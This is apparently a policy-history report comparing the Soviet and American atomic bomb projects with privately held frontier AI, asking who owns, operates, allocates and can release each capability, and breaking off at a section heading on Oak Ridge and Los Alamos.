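# State-Run Bomb Projects and Privately Held AI: What the Soviet and American Atomic Programs Imply for Control

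## What is being compared?

The United States and the Soviet Union built their first atomic bombs as state projects. The Manhattan District, part of the US Army Corps of Engineers, chose the sites, awarded the contracts and paid the bills for the American project. In the Soviet Union, the First Main Directorate (PGU, from its Russian initials) ran the work under a small committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria. Companies, by contrast, design frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also raise the money for the models and sell access to them, mostly from commercial data centers.

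Scholars and officials often compare AI with the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. Much of this talk uses the bomb to convey urgency or danger. This report asks a narrower question about who can command a capability of this kind, and how much that depends on whether the state owns it.

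### Two bomb projects, 1942 to 1949

President Franklin Roosevelt approved production of an atomic bomb in January 1942 and assigned plant construction to the Army that June. The American dates below come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Department of Energy history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 August 1942 | The Army sets up the Manhattan District in New York |
| 17 September 1942 | The Army puts Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge |
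| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| 16 July 1945 | Scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory explode a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, the Trinity test |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |
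| 20 August 1945 | Joseph Stalin signs the decree that creates the Special Committee and the First Main Directorate |
| 1 August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| 1 January 1947 | The Manhattan District hands its work to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

Soviet atomic research had been growing through the last part of the war, and the Soviet decree issued two weeks after Hiroshima turned it into an industry. The first Soviet test came four years after the decree, while the United States took just under three years to get from the founding of the Manhattan District to the Trinity test.

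The word "monopoly" has two senses in this history. The first is international, since the United States was the only country with the bomb until August 1949. The second is legal, since the 1946 Act gave the US government exclusive control of fissionable material, its production and related information. The Soviet test ended the first monopoly, but American citizens and companies were still bound by the second.

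### What a frontier model is made of

An AI model is software whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Engineers set these numbers by repeatedly running examples through the software, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights until the mistakes shrink. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. They then fit the model to particular uses in post-training, which relies much more on people, such as those who rate the model's answers so that it learns which kind to prefer.

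Developing AI takes data, skilled staff, money and compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models). The *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

AI models still need computing power after training ends. They use it for every answer, and "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, use more. A government could have shut down its reactor after extracting the plutonium and kept the bomb, whereas whoever holds a model needs a data center for as long as anyone is using it.

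Unlike nuclear terms, the word "frontier" also refers to different models over time. Uranium-235 is the same substance now as in 1945, so lawmakers could define fissionable material and expect the definition to last. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary soon afterwards, even if its weights have not changed.

Some AI companies train on their own hardware, while others rent it from a cloud provider. When an AI company rents, it has the weights and the people who know how to train the next model, but the provider has the buildings and chips and can in principle cut off the AI company's access. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, rents compute on a very large scale. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* reports that the company has spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and warns that capacity under contract does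 not necessarily have power and permits.

A project's cost no longer shows that only a government could attempt it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public as showing compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, which is somewhere near $40 billion at today's consumer prices. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because Anthropic's commitments cover future years and much of the compute will go to serving customers.

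Most frontier developers keep their weights private and let users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because the developer tends to withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year.

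### Four questions about control

To say that somebody "controls" a plant or a model runs together several powers that different people can hold. Four questions separate them:

- Who owns the assets?
- Who operates them?
- Who decides how to allocate the output?
- Who has release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a capability is made available?

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the world's first full-scale plutonium production reactor. It was a government installation and never in commercial service, as ASME's *#14 Hanford B Reactor* notes. But the chemical company DuPont designed and built it, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *B Reactor* names DuPont as its operator as well. Workers loaded the first fuel in September 1944, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. DuPont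 could not choose the destination of the plutonium, which went to Los Alamos and then into the Trinity device and the Nagasaki bomb. The reactor closed for good in February 1968 on the orders of the Atomic Energy Commission.

The history of who could authorize the use of the finished weapons is less tidy. Under the open-ended strike order of 25 July 1945, crews were to drop more bombs after the first "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Wellerstein (2018) reproduces that wording in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* and shows how abruptly it stopped applying. On 10 August, Groves told the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to use after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he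 had stopped the atomic bombing.

The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) recounts that three days later, an agreed pause on shipping the third bomb ran out and Groves could reach neither Marshall nor the secretary of war. Groves held the fissionable material back anyway, remarking that this exceeded his instructions. Within a week, release had gone from being determined, in effect, by a production schedule to being decided by the president, with Groves improvising in between. The episode shows that authority over release can move without a change in ownership, but it is a weak guide to what happens between a government and a company, because everyone involved worked for one government.

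The same questions apply to a Claude model. Anthropic owns the weights and operates the model, but cloud providers own much of the hardware it runs on. Anthropic allocates access largely through sales, which are not very secure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has bound itself to its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. The authority to release a model rests first with the company's leadership, within whatever limits the law sets. Gibbons likens the heads of frontier companies to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The comparison holds for how few people decide but not for the harm, which in the AI case comes later and through other people's misuse of the model, as Gibbons acknowledges.

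"Release" also has a broader meaning for a model than for a bomb. A developer can use a model only in-house, offer it inside an app, let outside programmers build on it, or publish the weights. It can reverse any of these except the last, because once the weights are public, people can keep and share copies that no developer or hosting site can delete. Anyone asking who has release authority over a model therefore has to specify which kind of release they mean.

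### Why a model is not a bomb

On questions of control, critics of the analogy between nuclear technology and AI have the stronger argument. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. A bomb can be used only once, as a weapon, and only governments may lawfully acquire one. Hatz notes that writers who favor the analogy often start from the dual use of nuclear technology, since reactors also make electricity. But when a government forbids private citizens to own plutonium, hardly anyone loses a tool they were using. A model that can find security flaws in software is useful to people repairing that software as well as to those attacking it, and the same model may also be drafting contracts, so restricting it harms ordinary users.

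Those users also pay for it. The Manhattan District never had to find a buyer, because Groves could get the money he needed with the backing of the White House. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, against those roughly $800 billion in commitments. The difference has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* concludes that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available, which makes it harder to stop the models from spreading. A firm can hold a model back for safety reasons, but it loses income by doing so.

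Bomb designs leaked in the 1940s, and espionage saved the Soviet project time, but the Soviets still had to mine and process uranium. In a decree of 20 August, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) told Beria to organize foreign intelligence work on atomic bombs. It also ordered a broad search for uranium, including deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and the construction of an industry to process it.

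Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. The weights are a computer file, and a thief with enough compute to run them can skip the training. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer can also gain some of a stronger model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. Once a company publishes a model's weights, very little can prevent their spread, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which adds that further training can cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

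Making a frontier model is an industrial undertaking that requires buildings and power lines, though copying one is not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, contrasts nuclear weapons, which need heavy infrastructure, with digital AI that advances in "small laboratories and computing clusters". That description does not fit a training run on a hundred thousand chips. It is uncertain how long training will need so much infrastructure, since distillation already lets smaller developers catch up cheaply and newer methods spread training across several sites. For now, though, a state that wanted to take control of frontier AI would find that much of it is fixed physical equipment.

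### A contrast to test

"State monopoly versus private firms" is a fair first description of the two cases, but closer study may show that it fits neither. A private company ran the B Reactor, although the bomb project was supposed to be the state's domain. Anthropic depends on other companies' hardware and operates under laws that a government can change. Hatz argues that the two technologies need not be alike for a comparison to be useful, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It would likewise be worth knowing that the contrast between public and private fails.

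Ownership and control may not need to be treated separately. If, in case after case, the owner of the assets also decides who operates them, where the output goes and what gets released, then the debate should be about ownership, and nationalization, the transfer of a company or its assets to the state, would change nearly everything. If different parties regularly hold these powers, a government might have the decisive say over a model it does not own, or it might take over an AI company and be unable to run it.

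## How did the Soviet state command its atomic project?

The Soviet state owned everything its atomic project needed years before the project made much progress. Research institutes had been state property since the 1917 revolution (Shamberg, 2001, *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*). Stalin authorized new research on uranium in September 1942. Yet in 1944 Laboratory No. 2, the Moscow institute run by the physicist Igor Kurchatov, had only 100 people, including support staff (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). The whole uranium industry had 500 people at the end of that year, according to Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*. In August 1945, with no change in ownership, the project gained a claim on people and materials that other parts of the state were already using.

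### The decree of 20 August 1945

The decree that founded the new system has thirteen clauses, the first of which names the nine members of the Special Committee. Most of them could commandeer people or resources. Beria, the chairman, controlled the NKVD, the interior commissariat that ran the labor camps. Georgy Malenkov ran the Communist Party apparatus, Nikolai Voznesensky headed the planning agency, Gosplan, and Boris Vannikov had managed munitions production during the war. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists.

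Clause 2 gives the Committee authority over all work on uranium, from geological surveys to the finished bomb. Clause 3 adds a Technical Council to examine research plans and designs before the Committee considers them. Eight of the Council's eleven members were scientists, but scientists were a small minority on the Committee, which made the decisions.

Clause 4 created the First Main Directorate, which directly supervised the laboratories, design offices and plants. The Directorate formally belonged to the cabinet but answered to the Special Committee. Under clauses 5 and 6, the Committee drew up the work plan for Stalin's approval and could issue orders binding on other agencies. When the Committee needed a government decision, it went straight to Stalin.

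Clauses 7 to 9 deal mainly with money. *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System* (Artemov, 2020) explains that Soviet annual plans normally came out of bargaining among factions at the top. The Special Committee bypassed this bargaining and set the Directorate's funding, workforce and supplies itself, and Gosplan entered them in the budget under "Special Expenditures". Clause 8 also set up a unit for the project inside Gosplan under Voznesensky's deputy, Nikolai Borisov, and clause 10 made him a deputy head of the Directorate. He could therefore request materials for the Directorate and arrange them through Gosplan. Clause 9 exempted the Directorate from registering its staff with the financial authorities.

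Clause 10 puts Vannikov in charge of the Directorate and relieves him of his munitions post. Clause 11 bars any organization or individual from interfering in the Directorate's work or demanding information about it without special permission from the State Defense Committee, which Stalin chaired.

Clause 12 gives the Special Committee ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the Directorate should take over. Shamberg lists several early transfers, including Laboratory No. 2; a munitions plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow; and Combine No. 6, the NKVD's uranium enterprise in Central Asia. The state owned them before and after the transfers, so the Directorate did not have to buy them.

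The last clause puts Beria in charge of foreign intelligence, including the army's spies. A month later the Committee set up a bureau under him to translate and process what the spies sent, so he both supervised the scientists and controlled their supply of stolen documents.

Most of the decree protects the project from the rest of the Soviet state. Finance officials, planners and rival ministries could have slowed it down, even though they all worked for the same state. Stalin could overrule any of them, but he could not settle every dispute over steel or engineers himself, so the decree gave a small group, the Special Committee, standing authority to do it for him. The State Defense Committee, the wartime body that issued the decree, was dissolved within weeks, and the Special Committee carried on under the cabinet.

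### One order on its way down

A second decree shows how the system worked in practice. In *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), dated 21 June 1946, the cabinet set out the work of Design Bureau 11, the weapons laboratory in the closed settlement of Sarov. The text is partly in code. It calls the bomb a "jet engine", and one of its tasks is to make the "spark plugs" work in step. These were almost certainly the detonators, which have to fire together if the explosives around a plutonium core are to compress it evenly. The order for them went down like this:

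1. Kurchatov, Vannikov, the bomb's chief designer Yuli Khariton and two other officials submitted the proposal.
2. The Council of Ministers adopted it over Stalin's signature.
3. The decree made the Minister of Agricultural Machine Building responsible for the task.
4. Research Institute No. 6, which belonged to that ministry, had to finish by 1 October 1946, and the decree named its chief, Zakoshchikov, as leader of the work.
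5. The minister had to report progress to the Special Committee every month.

Vannikov had become Minister of Agricultural Machine Building in March 1946, Shamberg explains, when the ministry inherited munitions plants that the atomic project could use. He therefore ran both the Directorate that needed the detonators and the ministry that was developing them. Dmitry Ustinov, the Minister of Armaments, had no such double role, but he also got deadlines. His designers at Plant No. 38 had until 1 January 1947 to develop the "gun" for the uranium bomb.

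An annex on supplies required the textile ministry to deliver 1,200 meters of carpet strip and 1,000 meters of silk, the automobile ministry to deliver 25 vehicles before the end of June, and the civil air fleet to deliver three aircraft. The trade ministry had to provide food for three meals a day. Nearly everything was scarce, and money did not guarantee that a buyer could find a truck or a desk, so the cabinet allocated goods directly. But its power had limits, and it could only tell the foreign trade ministry to look into obtaining one precision drilling machine.

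The Interior Ministry, the NKVD's successor, received up to 100 square kilometers of a nature reserve in Mordovia for the site, and officials had ten days to set the boundaries. Builders could start without an approved design or cost estimate, and the state would pay whatever they spent. Design Bureau 11 submitted its accounts only to the head of the Directorate, who also approved them.

Even with this authority, the state did not get a bomb on time. The USSR Council of Ministers had ordered the plutonium version ready for a ground test by 1 January 1948. The test took place on 29 August 1949, twenty months late. The first reactor able to make enough plutonium for the bomb started up only in June 1948, five months after the deadline. That reactor had needed more uranium than the Soviet Union could mine.

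### Where the uranium came from

Soviet officials had been trying to mine uranium in Central Asia since 1942, but could not find volunteers to dig it. Medvedev describes a wartime plan to send 450 students to the mine during their holidays. Camels and donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths, at 75 to 100 kilos per donkey.

In December 1944 Stalin handed uranium mining to the NKVD, which could force people to work. It sent deported Crimean Tatars to the mines, along with prisoners it selected from other camps for their experience in mining, chemistry or engineering. By August 1945 Combine No. 6, a uranium enterprise, had 2,295 prisoners. It processed about 10,000 tonnes of ore that year and 176,000 tonnes in 1947.

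Even so, the 1947 ore yielded only about 25 tonnes of uranium metal, while the first production reactor needed 150. Most of the reactor's first load came from stocks Soviet teams had found in Germany and from mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. At the start of 1953, according to Medvedev, those foreign mines still supplied almost half of the uranium in new reactors.

German prisoners of war did much of the digging there, and Medvedev puts their number at nearly 50,000 in 1948. Time magazine published a far higher figure from the British occupation authorities, of 300,000 men and women working in East German uranium mining. The British figure includes civilians and came from a Cold War rival observing from outside, so it is a better guide to the scale of the work than to the exact number of workers.

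### Builders, scientists and closed cities

The Interior Ministry's construction branch built the main atomic sites. The largest before the first test was Chelyabinsk-40, the plutonium complex near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, where the first 10,000 prisoners arrived in July 1946. Army construction battalions worked beside them. Many of these soldiers had been prisoners of the Germans or had lived under German occupation, which made them suspect. One veteran, Anatoly Osipov, told Medvedev that the authorities graded the men by who had liberated them. He said those freed by the Americans ranked lowest and got worse food and barracks.

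The state also assigned scientists and engineers to the project. Artemov describes mass call-ups of the "best workers" from all over the country, and the 1946 decree gave three officials one month to pick the staff of Design Bureau 11. Germans worked on the project too. Some had volunteered, often to escape hunger, but Soviet teams had deported many others. The National Security Archive notes that most could not go home until 1954 or 1955. Holloway (2004) reports in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* that they mainly worked on enriching uranium. That limits their part in the first bomb, which used plutonium. The enrichment plant in the Urals began industrial production only after the 1949 test.

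Scientists and managers lived in closed cities, which outsiders could not enter and whose locations were secret. Sarov became one of these, under the name Arzamas-16. The prisoners who had built it could reveal its location once their sentences ended. In December 1948 the Interior Ministry ordered 2,000 freed prisoners from Sarov to a special camp in the Magadan region, in the far northeast. By January 1952 that region held 10,348 people whom the authorities had sent there from secret sites to keep them quiet. Medvedev adds that Western intelligence services heard about the arrivals and wrongly concluded that the Soviets were planning an atomic power station.

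At the Urals plutonium site, the state's labor policy conflicted with its security policy. The police generals in charge had directed wartime deportations of ethnic minorities, which helped fill the camps that now supplied their workers. The generals were appalled to find large numbers of people from "enemy" nations building the country's most secret plant. Beria ordered these workers removed, but the construction managers needed every healthy worker to meet their deadlines, so they kept them and divided the territory instead. Plutonium workers, nearly all of them Russian, lived in a prosperous inner zone. Prisoners, soldiers, former convicts and local farmers, many of them not Russian, lived outside it.

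The secrecy still achieved its main purpose abroad. Five days before the first test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

### How many people, and how much money

Estimates of the workforce differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because writers count different things. In the Moscow Times article *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Medvedev claimed that the project had used millions of prisoners. He mostly inferred this from the scale of the construction. The same article quotes CIA documents from the 1970s that give figures for Chelyabinsk-40. Medvedev's later account draws on camp records and gives much lower numbers.

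| Site | Date | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | 1950 | 18,000 workers, including 7,210 prisoners | Medvedev |
| Chelyabinsk-40, plutonium | End of 1947 | 20,376 prisoners | Medvedev |
| Chelyabinsk-40 | 1948 | 45,000 builders, prisoners and soldiers | Medvedev |
| Chelyabinsk-40 | 1956 | About 60,000 convicts and 25,000 captive former soldiers | CIA, in The Moscow Times |
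| Arzamas-16, weapons laboratory | End of 1947 | More than 10,000 prisoners | Medvedev |
| Sverdlovsk-44, uranium enrichment | August 1949 | 10,000 prisoners | Medvedev |
| Whole industry | Late 1940s | Hundreds of thousands, including builders | Kruglov, in Holloway |

The prisoner figures for the four main domestic sites, from the rows dated 1947 to 1950, add up to somewhat under 50,000. This sum excludes soldiers, deportees, the mines of the far northeast and many smaller building sites, and it counts only the people present at one time. The total for the whole industry comes from Arkadii Kruglov, who worked in it for many years. The Kirkus Reviews summary of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* mentions hundreds of thousands of prisoners in the uranium mines and elsewhere. A total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible if it includes the East European mines and the turnover of workers,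 but the site records don't support a total in the millions.

The cost in rubles is harder to establish. The 1946 decree approved 30 million rubles for the first buildings of Design Bureau 11 and advanced it another 25 million. These sums are a poor guide to the final cost, because the state had agreed to cover actual spending. Artemov says that the budget financed the whole project "by actual need", with a special credit line at the State Bank that the Treasury later paid off. A project funded this way had little reason to keep the kind of budget that would let a historian calculate its cost.

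### What the rest of the economy paid

Officials called the project "task No. 1", and Stalin approved mobilizing resources for it regardless of other needs. Its requests for metal, fuel, electricity and equipment went automatically into the national allocation tables. Ministries sometimes objected that atomic orders would wreck their existing plans. By Artemov's account, the Special Committee ignored these objections and held the ministers personally responsible for the orders.

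After the first test, Stalin approved a plan to make 153 bombs between 1950 and 1954. Only he and the Committee knew its targets. The plan did not include running costs, and suppliers had to fill orders without advance notice of what they would have to provide. Other industries had to absorb the unexpected demands. By 1954 the country had 150 warheads, and Artemov calls this close match between plan and result a rare exception in Soviet planning. Artemov also concludes that the arrangement had a disorganizing effect on the economy, but does not quantify it.

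The Committee spent with some restraint. Several of its members were also responsible for the economy as a whole, and after Beria's fall in 1953 his accusers charged him with sabotaging the project by saving money.

The atomic project harmed the health of people who worked at the plants or lived near them. Medvedev quotes an official figure of 2,089 workers with radiation sickness at the plutonium complex during its early period. The plant discharged waste into the Techa river, whose water villagers drank and gave to their animals. According to later official reports, the contamination affected 124,000 people, with 935 cases of radiation sickness among them. The authorities waited until 1955 to move about 8,000 people away, because an earlier evacuation might have revealed the plant. There are no such statistics for the prisoners, who did not receive dosimeters.

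### Did coercion produce the speed?

Medvedev believes that the Gulag, the system of labor camps, was the main reason the Soviet Union built its atomic industry so quickly. His best evidence is that two years of decrees had produced almost no uranium, and output rose after the NKVD took over. In 1945 it would have been hard to move thousands of skilled people to remote mountains with wages alone, but the NKVD could send them there by force.

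An accident in January 1949, seven months before the country had its bomb, supports him too. The aluminum tubes inside the plutonium reactor had corroded and were leaking, so its operators had to shut it down. The safe course was to drop all the uranium into a pool of water below, but that would have damaged many of the fuel blocks, and there was not enough fresh uranium to replace them. Beria, Vannikov, Vannikov's deputy Avraamy Zavenyagin and Kurchatov decided to save the uranium. Over 39 days, workers pulled out about 39,000 highly radioactive blocks and sorted them by hand. Efim Slavsky, the chief engineer, recalled that all the men on the staff took part, along with thousands of prisoners.

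Managers probably would not have done this if their workers had been free to refuse. But force was only part of the explanation. Kurchatov understood the danger and still examined blocks in the reactor hall himself, which damaged his health. Slavsky said that most of the others did not know about the danger.

Forced labor is a weak main explanation because prisoners also worked on many other Soviet projects. Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, calculates that special military projects, chiefly atomic ones, made up 24.6 to 30.5 percent of the Interior Ministry's construction in 1947 and 1948, and 21.3 percent in 1949. The rest went to projects such as canals, railroads and dams. By 1953 the ministry needed 105 billion rubles to finish the projects it had begun, but its budget for the year was 13 billion. After Stalin's death the government scrapped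 projects worth 49 billion. Those projects also used prisoners, but they did not have priority for money and materials.

The people who ran the camps also had doubts about forced labor. In 1951 the interior minister, Sergei Kruglov, asked Beria to release 6,000 prisoners early so that they could work as free employees on two hydroelectric dams, which were short of people able to operate machinery. Khlevnyuk reads such requests as a sign that officials increasingly preferred free workers, who produced more and needed fewer guards. The Manhattan District had moved even faster than the Soviet project with paid labor, so coercion was not generally necessary for speed. The Soviet state used it in a ruined country in place of the wages and housing that might have drawn people to the sites.

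Priority explains more than prison labor does about how the atomic project differed from everything else the Soviet state was building. Holloway concludes, as quoted by Kirkus, that the command system could mobilize resources "on a massive scale" for a top-priority project. But priority also depended on coercing managers. Suppliers knew they could be prosecuted for failing to fill an atomic order. When the search for uranium fell behind, Stalin's government dismissed the geology minister and his first deputy for "political and organizational mistakes" and put other leading geologists on trial. Much of the disagreement over whether coercion or priority mattered more comes from treating the coercion of managers and the coercion of prisoners as the same thing. Threats against ministers enforced the project's priority, which then gave it a claim on resources, including prison labor.

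The state used rewards as well as threats. The 1946 decree raised salaries at the weapons laboratory by 75 to 100 percent and gave leading scientists a better ration than other staff. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the American bomb, writes in his New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book that Stalin and Beria kept a list of scientists to arrest if the test failed. The test succeeded, and they gave the same people many honors.

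Soviet scientists also had a head start from espionage, which gave them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, among other information, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. This saved them from pursuing designs that would have failed, although Khariton's team still checked everything in case the information was false. Their work on the hydrogen bomb shows that they could do more than copy. Peierls reports that spies contributed nothing useful to its design, yet the Soviets tested a first version in August 1953, four years after their first atomic bomb. By then they had reactors, laboratories and experienced teams, so this success does not show how they would have fared without the American design in 1945.

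Accounts differ on how good Soviet physics was before the war. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute that grew out of Laboratory No. 2, rank it with the best in the world. Holloway calls it a strong discipline. Peierls thought that Soviet nuclear physics was "not very strong", because researchers struggled to keep up with discoveries in the West. Soviet physicists did have real achievements, such as discovering in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. The bomb required enough trained people to understand the problem more than it required the world's best physics, and the Soviet Union had those people before Beria took charge.

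Historians now tend to list the causes together. Guth, Luescher and Richers (2018) name domestic physics, captive German scientists, intelligence, military industry and the Gulag. The project learned what to build from physics and intelligence, and the Gulag supplied much of the labor for mines and construction. Because the atomic project had priority, it got what it needed while other projects waited, which is the best single explanation of why it moved faster than they did. Even with priority, the project could not get uranium sooner, as the missed deadline shows.

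### What the physicists could bargain for

The scientists had a source of power that ministers lacked, because the state could replace a minister more easily than it could train another nuclear physicist. *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2020) observes that Soviet scientists also had more public prestige and more influence on important decisions than their Western colleagues.

Kurchatov used his position to keep control of scientific policy while experienced managers ran the plants. When Voznesensky asked the Directorate to contribute to a twenty-year economic plan, Vannikov and Kurchatov objected, arguing in part that the work would take Kurchatov away from more urgent tasks. Beria settled the matter in their favor.

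The bomb project protected Soviet physics as a whole. Marxist ideologues had helped destroy Soviet genetics, and after the war they turned on modern physics, but the leadership stopped them because it needed the physicists. According to *Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's book of the same title, Stalin told Beria to "Leave them in peace" and added that they could always shoot the physicists later. Jewish physicists on the project escaped persecution during the antisemitic campaign of Stalin's last months. The physicist Lev Landau remarked that the atom bomb was, for once, a defensive weapon.

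Scientists also learned to draw on prison labor. In September 1949 the president of the Academy of Sciences asked Beria for prisoners to build the academy a garage and some staff housing. The Interior Ministry turned him down because it had more requests than it could handle.

In November 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that scientists should lead the project. Beria had energy and good judgment, he wrote, but did not understand physics, like a conductor who waves the baton without knowing the score. Kapitsa proposed that leading scientists work alongside senior officials to keep their decisions scientifically sound, and he wanted to leave if nothing changed. Stalin let him go in December and left Beria in charge. The state needed its physicists, but it could manage without Kapitsa because Kurchatov was still at work. In August 1946 Kapitsa also lost the directorship of his institute, though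 he escaped arrest.

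## How much of the Manhattan Project was in private hands?

The Special Committee could give a Soviet minister a task and a deadline, but Groves, who headed the Manhattan District, had to persuade companies to join. In late 1942 he wanted DuPont to build and run the plutonium works. DuPont kept raising objections, even though the country was at war and Groves had the president's support.

The arrangement they reached became the pattern for the American atomic industry. Under this government-owned, contractor-operated system, the government owns a plant and a private company or university runs it under contract. Companies and universities employed nearly everyone who worked on the bomb, but the government owned the plants that made its explosive.

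### How DuPont came to build Hanford

DuPont's managers learned gradually what they were working on. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* reproduces a September 1943 account by the company and the government. In the summer of 1942, DuPont lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago, knowing only that the work had great military importance. In October it agreed to help design a small separation plant, still without knowing what the product was for or how it would be made.

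The government explained the project to DuPont in November 1942. DuPont's staff spent three days in Chicago and reported serious difficulties but no obvious reason the plutonium process had to fail. When the government asked the company to go ahead, DuPont suggested first comparing plutonium with the two other routes to a bomb. A committee of five, three of them DuPont employees, made the comparison in six days. The government asked again in December, and DuPont repeated that it was reluctant. The government insisted, and the company signed a contract on 21 December.

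DuPont had good reasons to hesitate. Even by September 1943, laboratories had made only about four millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was supposed to make about a pound a day. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, a reactor could burst and spread radioactive smoke. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought the job "about equivalent to perpetual motion", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He also remembered the years after the First World War, when critics accused DuPont of stirring up the war to sell gunpowder.

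The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) says a telephone call from Roosevelt changed Carpenter's mind, but Carpenter recalled that Groves passed on the president's wishes. Either way, the government was pressing hard, but DuPont had some bargaining power. In a memoir excerpted in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), Groves wrote that he had concluded no other firm could handle every phase of the plutonium work. DuPont used this power mainly to protect itself from blame and loss.

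### Who did what at Hanford

The government chose a site on the Columbia River. It set out to buy about 220 square miles for the plant and a staff village, and to lease about 400 more to keep other people out. Scientists at the University of Chicago supplied the process. DuPont recommended the equipment, the university agreed, and the government accepted the choice.

DuPont provided the engineers and managers and kept them on company pay, which was 1.5 to 2.5 times what the government or a university paid for similar work. Few of its best managers would have volunteered for Hanford on a civil servant's salary. The government reimbursed all of DuPont's costs, including a share of its overhead, and took possession of everything the plant made, including the plutonium and the radioactive waste. DuPont was glad not to own the waste. The company could leave nine months after the war ended.

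Liability was harder to settle. Groves explains in a passage of his memoir, reposted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), that ordinary insurance was impossible. Insurers spread large risks among many firms, and all of them would have had to know the secret. Even with full knowledge, they could not have priced the risk, because radiation injuries might take years to appear. Groves had in mind the women who painted luminous watch dials during the First World War and fell ill long afterwards.

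The government therefore took on all the unusual hazards. It created a fund for smaller claims and let DuPont hold the money so that the money would still be available years later, but government officials had to approve each payment. DuPont also wanted the president's assurance, so Roosevelt initialed a letter describing the arrangement, and the company kept a photographic copy.

DuPont asked for no profit and no patent rights. The contract needed a fee for legal reasons, so the parties set it at one dollar. According to Groves, the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, and auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck*, however, reported in 1950 that the government had only just paid.

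DuPont's engineers still made important decisions. The 1943 memorandum describes reactors with about 1,500 tubes for uranium and warns that by-products of the reaction might "poison" it. DuPont built the B Reactor with 2,004 tubes to leave a margin for surprises. Soon after the reactor started, xenon, one of the by-products, absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction died away. Operators overcame the effect by loading uranium into the spare tubes. If DuPont had built only what the physicists asked for, the reactor probably could not have run at full power.

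General Electric took over from DuPont in September 1946. It also bargained, and got a government-funded nuclear laboratory near its base in Schenectady, New York. But the government kept the reactors, the land and the plutonium. Staggers notes in *The Managers* that a long line of other industrial firms followed General Electric at Hanford. DuPont had vowed to stay out of the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive's *DuPont Joins the Team*. But in 1950 DuPont agreed to build a plant for hydrogen bomb materials, again for a dollar.

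### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

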